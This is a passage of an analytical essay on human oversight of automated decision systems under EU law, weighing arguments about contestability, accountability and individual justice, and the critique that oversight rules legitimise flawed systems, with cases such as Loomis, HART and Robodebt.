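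Huq objects that dignity may be just as good a reason to use machines. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank people within minutes, air their failings in public, and dislike them for bad reasons. Some people would rather have an impersonal process that doesn't judge them. An applicant whose debts come from a divorce may not want to discuss the divorce with a bank employee. Huq also suspects that people want a human partly out of habit, and that what now seems dehumanising may seem ordinary to the next generation.

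This is a good objection to requiring a human in every case, but a weaker one to giving people the option, since an applicant who prefers the machine could decline to see an officer. Article 14 does not give applicants that choice.

The officer who approves every output largely meets the strong version, because she is human and may need a loan herself one day. But she has paid no attention to the applicant, and it's hard to see how her approval is more respectful than the software's output alone. If defenders of the strong version reply that respect requires attention, they have switched to the weak version, which she does not meet.

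### Contestability

A decision is contestable if the person affected can object to it and someone can hear the objection and change the result. Contestability matters because people often know things about themselves that a database doesn't contain or gets wrong. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

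Overseers make a decision contestable only if the person affected can reach them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. For Ji, the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. Article 14 also focuses on the professional. It equips a loan officer to oversee the system, for example, but doesn't give the applicant access to her.

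A decision can also be contestable without an overseer at the first stage. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms may remove posts automatically, but appropriately qualified staff must take part in handling complaints. Even if an officer approves every output at the first stage, people can still contest the decisions if someone else handles appeals properly. They lose that ability if the same officer also rejects every appeal. One drawback of leaving human review to the appeal stage is delay, since a post about the next day's election may be restored too late to matter.

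Huq's main objection is that appeals may not reduce errors overall. Money, information and social class affect who appeals, so the people who do are not always those with the best case. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims for a benefit, 100 of them wrongly. Of the people it wrongly refused, 50 appeal, and so do 200 of those it rightly refused. A reviewer who judges 80% of appeals correctly will grant 40 deserved claims, but also 40 undeserved ones. With 60 wrong refusals remaining and 40 wrong grants added, the total is still 100 errors.

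Still, the number of people wrongly refused a benefit falls from 100 to 60, while 40 people now receive one they shouldn't. If a wrongful refusal leaves a family homeless, the appeals were worthwhile. Huq replies that undeserved grants also have victims, because the benefit could have gone to someone in need. This objection is serious when the supply of flats is limited, but less so when an undeserved grant costs only a little public money.

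Huq also argues that an appeal is often pointless because the law fixes in advance which facts count. If only income matters, a claimant's moving story cannot change the result. This argument holds for new considerations but not for false data, because the claimant can still show that the income on file belongs to somebody else.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", backed by audits and better data, instead of a right to a human decision. On this view, an error in one case doesn't prove that the person was wronged, because every system, including criminal trials, makes some errors. But people convicted in criminal trials can appeal. An audit might show that a background check confuses one person in a hundred with someone else, and lead to a better check, without identifying those people. Having both audits and appeals seems reasonable, although Huq is right that money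 spent on one can't be spent on the other.

### Accountability

One argument for human oversight is that someone must be accountable when an AI system causes harm. Software can't be, because it has no legal personality, cannot pay compensation, and isn't deterred by penalties. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a diagnostic system whose error leads to the wrong treatment. If a trained doctor has to review and confirm each diagnosis, there is a person who can answer for the harm.

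But this conclusion requires another premise, because the hospital and the software company are also legal persons. They can pay compensation and usually have more money than the doctor, so the law could hold them liable without requiring a human overseer. To justify an overseer, one must also assume that somebody close to the decision should know enough about it to explain and defend it, or that people take more care when they are personally answerable.

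Both additions are plausible, but they apply only to overseers with some control. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person can legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, she might only be taking the blame for other people's choices (see "The objection that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems").

An officer who approves every output therefore provides accountability in a formal sense, because her name is on the file and a court or manager knows whom to ask. But she can't explain why the applicant was refused, and punishing her won't improve the software. It is fair to hold her responsible if she had the time and authority to check and chose not to, but if the bank gave her a minute per file, the bank should bear most of the responsibility.

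### Justice in the individual case

Even accurate rules and statistics can be wrong about an unusual person. An applicant may have missed three payments because she was in a coma, and a model trained on few such cases will treat her like anyone else who missed three payments. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this concern to Aristotle, who thought that general statements cannot do justice to some human conduct. German lawyers call the ideal of justice in the particular case *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*.

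*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which requires someone to assess a case on its own merits, without generalising from previous cases. Statistical models work by generalising from previous cases, and more data would only refine those generalisations. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly finds predictive algorithms in the courts incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in whole populations.

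The usual reply is that discretion makes decisions inconsistent. US federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges could adapt sentences more freely. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and that some studies found racial disparities also grew. Binns also recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that giving only some people a careful human assessment creates a new inequity.

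It is also unclear how much individual attention human decision-makers give people. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This weakens the contrast between the attentive judge and the crude machine. However, it doesn't refute the case for discretion, since a decision tree could match a judge in nearly all cases and miss the few in which she noticed something unusual.

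How strong a claim people have to individual treatment may depend on what the decision is for. Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistics for predictions, as legislators do when they require seat belts, but holding someone responsible for a past act is different. Huq illustrates the difference with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can infer that the screen is probably blue, but a friend who walks past can see that it is, so only the friend's belief responds to the fact itself. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner made an unlucky guess, whereas the friend's eyesight may be faulty.

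By this distinction, the people MIDAS accused of fraud had a stronger claim to individual evidence than our loan applicant, since the bank only wants to predict whether she will repay. Sentencing is harder to classify because it may use a prediction to decide a punishment. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that punishing people on the basis of predictions infringes their right to be treated as individuals, even if the predictions are made fairer.

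An officer who approves every output does nothing for justice in the individual case, because the woman who was in a coma gets the same decision she would have got from the software alone.

### Whether Article 14 can serve these purposes

Corrêa and colleagues ask whether Article 14 can be read as a rule about fairness. They find three links between oversight and fairness: overseers can counteract discrimination, be held accountable, and bring empathy to a decision. In their example of empathy, a teacher learns that a failing student has a learning disability and arranges support, whereas software would only have recorded the low marks.

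The link to discrimination has the firmest basis in the text. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, and freedom from discrimination is one of them, so an overseer who ignores discriminatory scores is not doing what the article is for. The other two links are less secure. The Act does not set out rules on liability, and nothing in Article 14 mentions empathy. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act supports the three purposes only in part, for four reasons:

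- The provider chooses many of the oversight measures but may not know the setting in which the deployer will use the system, and the Act doesn't explicitly make them cooperate before first use.
- The required measures are mainly technical, with no explicit reference to organisational ones.
- The Act doesn't allow for the side effects of explanations, which people may take as a sign that a system is competent without examining them.
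- No provision guarantees overseers enough time.

The second and fourth complaints are somewhat overstated given the deployer's duties under Article 26, since "necessary support" should include time. The first is more serious. A scoring company may not know that one branch of a bank serves many recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the officer there may be unable to change an interface that hides this problem. Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to discuss oversight before the system goes into use. They also propose flexible interfaces, which would let a bank require its officers to assess an application before seeing the score. Neither proposal requires amending the Act, and the Commission could include both in its guidelines.

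In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto raise the more basic question of why human involvement should make a decision legitimate at all, which they find unclear. The mere presence of a human might imply accountability, or the human might be largely symbolic and have little power to correct anything. Schwemer and Koivisto complain that EU law uses several forms of human involvement without a shared vocabulary. The AI Act requires oversight of a system, the GDPR provides for intervention in an automated decision, and the Digital Services Act requires human review of complaints. They suggest common definitions and want evidence on when human input works instead of an assumption that it does.

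Some critics object to what they call human exceptionalism, the tendency to trust people because their flaws are at least familiar. This tendency can protect bad practices just because humans carry them out, and lead lawmakers to ignore improvements from well-designed automation.

Human flaws are familiar, which has some value when someone wants to contest a decision. An applicant knows what it means for a bank officer to be tired, prejudiced or badly informed, and can say so in a complaint, while few people would know how to challenge a statistical model. But familiarity doesn't make errors less frequent. If software made fewer mistakes than the officers, and they could not improve on its decisions, the bank would need a reason to keep the officers other than correcting errors.

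## The objection that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Some critics argue that requiring a human overseer can do harm by making bad software easier to defend, because the overseer's presence reassures legislators, judges and members of the public who might otherwise have rejected it. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and other researchers and a European authority have since taken it up.

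### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents that tell governments how people should oversee algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial American software that assesses criminal defendants or the risk of child neglect. Green uses "human oversight" for a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, which excludes audits and decisions about whether to use the software at all. The documents call for three kinds of oversight:

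- Twenty, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Many of them also let the person affected ask for a human to look at the decision afterwards.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. For example, the organisation behind a risk score for defendants awaiting trial emphasises that judges are "not required" to follow it.
- Seven, including the 2021 draft of the AI Act, want human input to be "meaningful". None defines this precisely. Between them they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

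These numbers don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. Green looked for recent laws and well-known controversies instead of drawing a sample, and ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern the American risk tools.

Green argues that all three approaches fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the systems that cause public outcry, because a person makes the final decision in those cases. Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly, and Green reads the research as showing that they usually do, following wrong advice and overriding good advice (see "Whether human overseers correct errors and discrimination"). Rules on meaningful input don't solve this problem, because most overseers in high-stakes settings can already override the software, explanations can make them trust it even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating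 it.

Green infers that oversight rules give people a false sense of security and shift responsibility from those who choose the software to those who operate it.

The main example of false security is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate and biased, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

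Green objects that the court wanted the scores to improve sentences without changing any of them. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some, and judges have no reason to look at scores that may not change any. This is a little unfair to the court, which could find that a score had made no difference to one sentence without holding that scores may never make a difference. Green argues more convincingly that the court should have examined the software more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it. Similarly, an agency that wants its staff to override an algorithm often because it doesn't trust the algorithm would do better to improve it or stop using it.

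Green describes how agencies can promote an algorithm's strengths while citing human oversight to avoid responsibility for its flaws. The Austrian employment service praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics pointed out its limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind it immediately blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had investigated badly, and the department disciplined them. But Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had introduced a technology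 known to be less accurate on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

### What the conclusion needs beyond the evidence

Even if people oversee algorithms badly, as Green argues, oversight rules don't necessarily legitimise flawed systems, because the rules might have no effect. They do harm only if they change what somebody does. For example, a legislature might permit a system, or an agency might skip a test, because it expects an overseer to catch the errors.

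Green's cases show officials citing human discretion to defend their software, but not what they would have done without that defence. The Detroit police introduced facial recognition despite considerable opposition, and might have done so even if no officer had been required to check the matches. Laws that make human review a condition of using a system are better evidence. Washington State lets its agencies base high-impact decisions on facial recognition only if the decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". If that review doesn't work, the state has relied on a faulty safeguard to justify the practice.

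This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to the ruling in *Loomis*, because oversight is only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A provider cannot skip accuracy testing on the grounds that a loan officer will check the scores. But the Act relies on overseers especially for the risks that remain after testing, so Green's doubts still apply to that part of the protection.

The claim about responsibility also assumes that blaming the operator frees the leaders from blame. This often happens in politics, but a law can hold both an agency responsible for buying bad software and an employee responsible for ignoring an obvious mistake.

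Green also argues that even perfect overseers, who caught every false match, could not make facial recognition acceptable to people who object to mass surveillance. Such overseers would make the technology harder to oppose, because critics could no longer point to its errors. That is true, but it is a strange complaint about oversight in particular, since any improvement in the software would have the same effect. The argument is better understood as a reason for legislators to decide whether to allow a use of AI before they discuss who should oversee it.

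### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but here the operator protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody planned it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so the plane gave the pilots control with no automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down. Eventually the angle was so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings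 became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators named the crew's responses as a cause, along with training and the plane's feedback to the crew. American news reports focused on the pilots. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

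Elish also points out that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People perform worse after such sudden handovers, but the certificate covers only the software. If an accident results from the way the pilot and autopilot interact, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Article 14 could have a similar effect. A provider complies by supplying software that a loan officer can understand, override and stop. If she misses a pattern of discrimination, the provider can point to the override button and the bank to the training it gave her. She has some protection because the duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on the provider and the bank, not on her. But the bank could still dismiss her and tell customers that it had dealt with the problem.

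The operator does not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, because a software error led technicians to believe that it had not delivered a dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had established that the manufacturer was at fault. So operators are probably most at risk of blame when an accident is spectacular and journalists need an explanation the same day.

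Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few famous accidents show that blaming a person can be a convenient way to defend a system, even when that person was supposed to be a safeguard against it, but they can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

### "Human in the loop" as reassurance

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, they explain, a control loop is a real circuit in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the machine. A person who can change those instructions is literally in the loop. People mean an information loop when they ask a colleague to keep them in the loop. They want to know what is going on, but nobody normally expects them to act.

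Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems have no control loop of this kind. A bank gets its information about an applicant from many sources and does not routinely send its decision back to them. The phrase "in the loop" therefore suggests control where the person may have only information. A bank could describe an officer as "in the loop" because she receives a weekly list of refusals, even though the refusal letters have already been sent.

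Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. Saying that a human is involved reassures people without telling them what she can see, when she can intervene, or whether her interventions change anything. Wilson and colleagues advise readers who come across such a claim to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. If she has no evident effect on the decisions, the claim is probably humanwashing.

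This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the circuit. An officer who must approve every refusal and can reverse it does control the result, whether or not one can draw the process as a loop. Wilson and colleagues also don't measure how often organisations use the phrase misleadingly or how it affects the people who hear it. (For experiments on the latter, see "Whether human involvement raises public trust in AI".)

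An organisation's own records may not show whether its reviewers exercise independent judgment. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the practical capacity for such judgment. They point out that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the software may be very good or the review may be a formality.

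### When a nominal human removes a protection

Organisations can have a legal reason to add a human who does nothing. Article 22 of the GDPR and 19 other documents in Green's survey restrict decisions only when they are solely automated. Read literally, these rules stop applying if a human is involved in any way.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 20,000 loans a year, and 1,000 of the applicants use their right to human intervention. If each case takes half an hour, the bank needs 500 hours of staff time. If an officer instead spends a minute confirming each of the 20,000 refusals, the bank needs only about 333 hours, and on the literal reading no applicant has a right to the half-hour review any more. The nominal review saves the bank staff time but leaves the applicants who would have had a proper review worse off.

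European authorities have rejected the literal reading. Their 2018 guidance requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice did not treat it as decisive that employees formally made the loan decisions. The bank in the example might therefore lose in court, but an applicant would first have to find out that the officer spends a minute on each file and show that this is too little (see "Whether effective oversight can be defined, tested and enforced").

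Wilson and colleagues report a similar incentive in the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to describe their systems that way. Under the GDPR's right of access, people can request their personal data however an organisation made its decision, although some of the information about automated decisions is harder to get. Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far in treating this right as another protection that disappears when a human is involved.

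The AI Act doesn't create the same loophole for credit scoring, since its duties apply even if a bank officer reviews every score. The bank may still be tempted to appoint a nominal overseer because that is the cheapest way to appear compliant.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's diagnosis

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, endorsed much of this criticism. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing in its TechDispatch series, lists twelve common assumptions that it considers flawed:

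- About the technology: systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected, and they will hand control to a person in unusual cases.
- About people and technology together: automation does not influence human judgment; a decision is not automated if a human supervises it; overseers have the authority to decide; humans and machines work better in combination; overseers have adequate means of overriding the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
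- About people: overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions", which means that they want to reduce the risks to everyone affected.

Several of the EDPS's examples involve bad management more than bad judgment. Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the software, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but many didn't do so properly because their targets rewarded quantity over accuracy.

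Like Green, the EDPS concludes that relying on human operators as the final safeguard "risks legitimizing defective and controversial systems". It wants authorities to prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights rather than rely on overseers to correct the results. Its agreement isn't independent confirmation, since Green's article is among its sources, and the EDPS says the briefing is not an interpretation of the law. Still, the briefing shows that the objection has spread from academic journals to an EU authority. The EDPS also spends much of the briefing on how to improve oversight, so it evidently considers the problem at least partly solvable.

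The EDPS's account of the police in Durham, in north-east England, is doubtful. Durham Constabulary used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. (The EDPS dates this to 2017, but the University of Cambridge's *helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* gives mid-2016.) According to the EDPS, officers kept the final decision but "frequently followed" the tool's recommendation, which it calls a classic case of automation bias. It cites Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019), an article about over-reliance in hospitals, courts and cars that mentions neither Durham nor HART.

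Other evidence points, if anything, in the opposite direction. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, report that officers had to make their own forecast whenever they used HART, and that their forecasts matched the tool's only 55.5% of the time. They do not report how often officers followed the tool when deciding what to do with a suspect. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, told MPs in December 2017 that she had no figures, but that officers "go against the algorithmic forecast". Urwin was not a neutral witness, because she led the project.

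HART may have constrained officers' decisions even if they had no automation bias. According to the WIRED UK article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, only people in the moderate-risk category could join Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid a conviction. If officers had to use HART's category, a wrong forecast would have excluded someone however critically the officer assessed it. Oswald and colleagues maintain that officers kept their discretion.

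HART was also only slightly more accurate than the officers overseeing it. In the pilot, its forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and the officers' 52.2% (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). The force stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and meet ethical and legal requirements.

The EDPS also discusses the 2020 exam results in England, where the exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades using an algorithm based on schools' past performance. The EDPS writes that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that disadvantaged students suffered most. (The 40% probably refers to grades, not students, since most students take several subjects.) When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, it faced non-disclosure agreements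 and limited engagement. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

The EDPS treats this as symbolic oversight, but the people it describes were advisers rather than overseers who monitored the system in use and could correct a grade. The case is a good argument for giving experts some authority, but weaker evidence that overseers fail or that their presence makes the public accept a bad system.

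### Replies to the objection

One possible reply is that imperfect oversight is better than none. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by screening software. In its summary of the study, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that overriding errors is more feasible where people have experience making the decisions without an automated system. Michigan's MIDAS system was also wrong less often when a person took part. Green answers that most of the evidence is against this reply.

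But even if an overseer reduces errors, an oversight rule can increase them by reassuring an agency enough to adopt software. Suppose officials who decide 1,000 benefit claims by hand get 60 wrong. Software alone would get 100 wrong, and software with an overseer gets 80 wrong. The overseer prevents 20 errors. If the agency would have kept deciding claims by hand without the rule, though, the rule has caused 20 additional errors.

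Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the agency would otherwise have run the software alone, in which case the rule has prevented 20 errors. Let *p* be the probability that the agency would have continued by hand without the rule. The expected number of errors without the rule is then 60*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 40*p*. With the rule it is 80, assuming that the agency adopts the software. So in this example the rule reduces expected errors only if *p* is less than one half.

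Much of the disagreement is therefore about what governments and companies would do without an oversight rule. Green notes that governments often adopt algorithms to save money, which suggests that many would automate with or without an overseer. But several American jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition, so for some technologies, not using them at all is a realistic alternative. The objection is much stronger when the law would forbid a system without human review, as in Washington, because the review then makes its use possible. If the system is legal anyway, a duty to oversee it can encourage its use only by making it look safer.

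Another reply is that failures in practice call for better rules. This fits the Polish and Australian cases well, since a regulator can require reasonable workloads and forbid managers from punishing overrides. Article 26 already requires deployers to give overseers authority, training and support, though it is not yet clear how regulators will interpret these terms. Green accepts that better design may help, for example if people must make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, but considers how much it could help an open empirical question.

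Green doubts that this will be enough, because of a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This difficulty is serious if the overseer has only the information given to the software, but less so if she knows something else relevant, for instance that the income in an applicant's file belongs to somebody else.

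Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it, rather than let algorithms run without overseers (see "The proposal to design oversight around the failings of overseers"). The burden of proof would fall on the agency, because Green would presume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. By contrast, Articles 14 and 26 require providers to make effective oversight possible and deployers to assign competent people to it, but neither article expressly requires anyone to show, before a system goes into use, that the overseers reduce harm.

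## The objection that trust is the wrong aim for an oversight rule

The European Commission wanted its AI rules to make people trust the technology and use it more. Critics of this aim object that adding an overseer can make people trust a system without improving it, that the EU calls a system trustworthy when someone has merely judged its risks acceptable, and that a machine may not be the kind of thing anyone can trust.

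### Trust without trustworthiness

In *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, Markus Langer and colleagues imagine two short-staffed hospitals that use a system called DocBot to develop treatment plans. AutoMedica uses the plans as they are, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and can change them. Most people would probably trust BetterTogether more, but they may be wrong about what the doctors add.

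A patient who hears that a doctor is involved may infer several things, and any of them can be false:

- **The doctor catches errors.** She may not recognise them. Suppose DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. A doctor who always substituted her own judgment would lower the hospital's accuracy to 80%. She improves on DocBot only if she can tell which of its answers are wrong.
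- **The doctor can explain the plan.** DocBot's reasoning may be as opaque to her as it is to the patient. She might still offer a plausible medical reason that had nothing to do with DocBot's output.
- **The patient can appeal to the doctor.** People tend to think a human is easier to talk to and to persuade. But persuading the doctor is useless if the hospital doesn't let her depart from DocBot's plan.
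- **Someone is accountable.** The doctor's name is on the plan, but if she had no control over it, she may only be there to take the blame.

Some patients may accept DocBot more readily without inferring anything, simply because they are used to doctors. Langer and colleagues compare this with the image of a credit card that a phone displays during a payment. The image makes the payment feel familiar but doesn't make it any safer. (For experiments on how people respond to a human's presence, see "Whether human involvement raises public trust in AI".)

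BetterTogether could therefore win more trust than AutoMedica while giving its patients the same treatment. Some of that additional trust may still be warranted. If a doctor there can arrange a second opinion, a patient is right to trust BetterTogether more for that reason, even if the doctor never improves a plan. The patient would be wrong only to assume that the plans are also more accurate. Langer and colleagues criticise the AI Act for concentrating on risk and neglecting contributions of this kind, such as transparency and the chance to contest a decision.

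The argument is strongest against using trust to measure success. Suppose a health ministry judged oversight by the share of patients who accept DocBot. A doctor who spent ten seconds reviewing each plan might raise that share as much as one who spent half an hour, because patients rarely see the review. The shorter review would also cost much less, so hospitals would have a financial incentive to provide only nominal oversight. If the ministry wanted patients' trust to be warranted, it would have to measure what doctors change in the plans and whether those changes are improvements.

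Warranted trust is therefore still a reasonable aim. Langer and colleagues themselves want oversight to produce "well-founded trust", but they object to the assumption that a human's presence is enough to produce it.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal and considered only AI in public institutions, though much of their reasoning applies more widely.

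The objection starts from the wording of the proposed AI Act, which prohibited AI systems with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks in high-risk systems to be "acceptable". Providers had to have high-risk systems checked against the legal requirements before selling them. The stated purpose of this check, called a conformity assessment, was to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". In effect, a system counted as trustworthy once someone had found its risks acceptable. The final Act still requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to a level that is "judged to be acceptable".

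Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment. Tests can show that one in ten of DocBot's plans is wrong, but not whether a hospital should accept that. That depends on how badly the errors hurt patients, what the alternative is, and which patients bear the risk. People even disagree about which errors are worse. In a study that Laux and colleagues review, participants were more troubled when an algorithm failed to predict that someone would reoffend than when it wrongly predicted that someone would. Many criminal justice systems follow the opposite principle, that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

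Under the proposal, AI developers would mostly make this judgment themselves. Many could choose between checking their own systems and hiring an outside assessor. An outside assessor might not be impartial either, because the developer could select it and would pay it, which gives it a reason to be lenient in the hope of more work. The proposal gave no defined role to the people the systems make decisions about. Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic because experts decide which risks the public should accept.

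The final Act still lets companies assess their own products for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. AI in medical devices is more likely to need an outside assessment, so the complaint about self-assessment is weaker for DocBot than for our loan applicant's bank.

Even a fair judgment before sale would not settle whether a system is trustworthy. A hospital might use DocBot on patients unlike those in the tests, or ignore complaints about it. Laux and colleagues therefore argue that developers and institutions must keep earning trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability. They add that someone must actually hold a hospital to account, not just be able to.

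The official label "trustworthy" also does not ensure that people will trust a system. In research on other risks, trust in institutions and acceptance of risk usually go together, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust makes people accept risks, the public must already trust the AI Act for it to have the desired effect. If people instead trust technologies whose risks they already accept, their own opinion of AI matters more than a developer's assessment. Laux and colleagues also warn that trust could be "gameable", since a developer might raise it in the short run by adding an ineffective overseer.

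This would fail as an objection to setting a threshold for risk, because no medicine or bridge is perfectly safe and every safety law has to tolerate some danger. The final Act also requires more than an assessment before sale. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems and suspend their use if they become dangerous, which is at least part of the continuing process that Laux and colleagues want.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* defends the Act more directly. High-risk systems carry the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. People who cannot examine a system themselves can use the marking as a shortcut. Regulators supervise the certification process, so these people have more assurance than if they trusted the system blindly. This is a sensible division of labour, and people rely on similar shortcuts when they buy toys or electrical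 goods. But where the provider has assessed its own system, anyone who trusts the marking is largely trusting the provider, at least until a regulator examines the system.

Laux and colleagues would rely more on impartial intermediaries, such as trustworthy auditors. They also find support in the ethical literature for more public participation. The study on reoffending shows why participation is not enough on its own, since members of the public may prefer an error that the law has good reason to avoid, and someone still has to decide whose view counts.

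For human oversight, the confusion matters most when a provider counts the overseer among its safety measures. Suppose the makers of DocBot know that 10% of its plans are wrong. They assume that doctors will catch half of these, and judge the remaining 5% acceptable. If the doctors catch none, patients face twice the risk that anyone accepted. The remedy is to test the doctors along with the software, which is a reason to gather better evidence about oversight, not to abandon it. Article 14 also doesn't depend on the language of trustworthiness, and according to *Beyond trustworthy AI*, the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust.

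### Trust and reliance

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Shortly after their publication, he attacked them in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an article in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively.

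Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, separates this point about the concept from Metzinger's political attack on it. Metzinger also called the idea a "marketing narrative invented by industry" and said ethics debates were decoration for an investment strategy. The political charge is partly right, since the Commission openly wanted more people to use AI, but a rule made for commercial reasons can still protect people. Metzinger did not reject the whole project, and in the same op-ed called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger said Europe's basic idea was exactly right and that ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe an advantage over the United States and China.

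The conceptual point draws on an older distinction between trust and reliance. If a shelf I rely on to hold my books collapses, I will be annoyed, but if a friend who promised to look after the books sells them, I will feel betrayed. On the standard philosophical view, I trusted only the friend, because only the friend could have cared about me or recognised an obligation to me.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to AI by dividing trust into five parts. The person who trusts someone to do something

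1. is confident that they will do it,
2. believes that they are competent to do it,
3. is vulnerable if they don't,
4. may feel betrayed if they don't, and
5. has some view of why they will do it.

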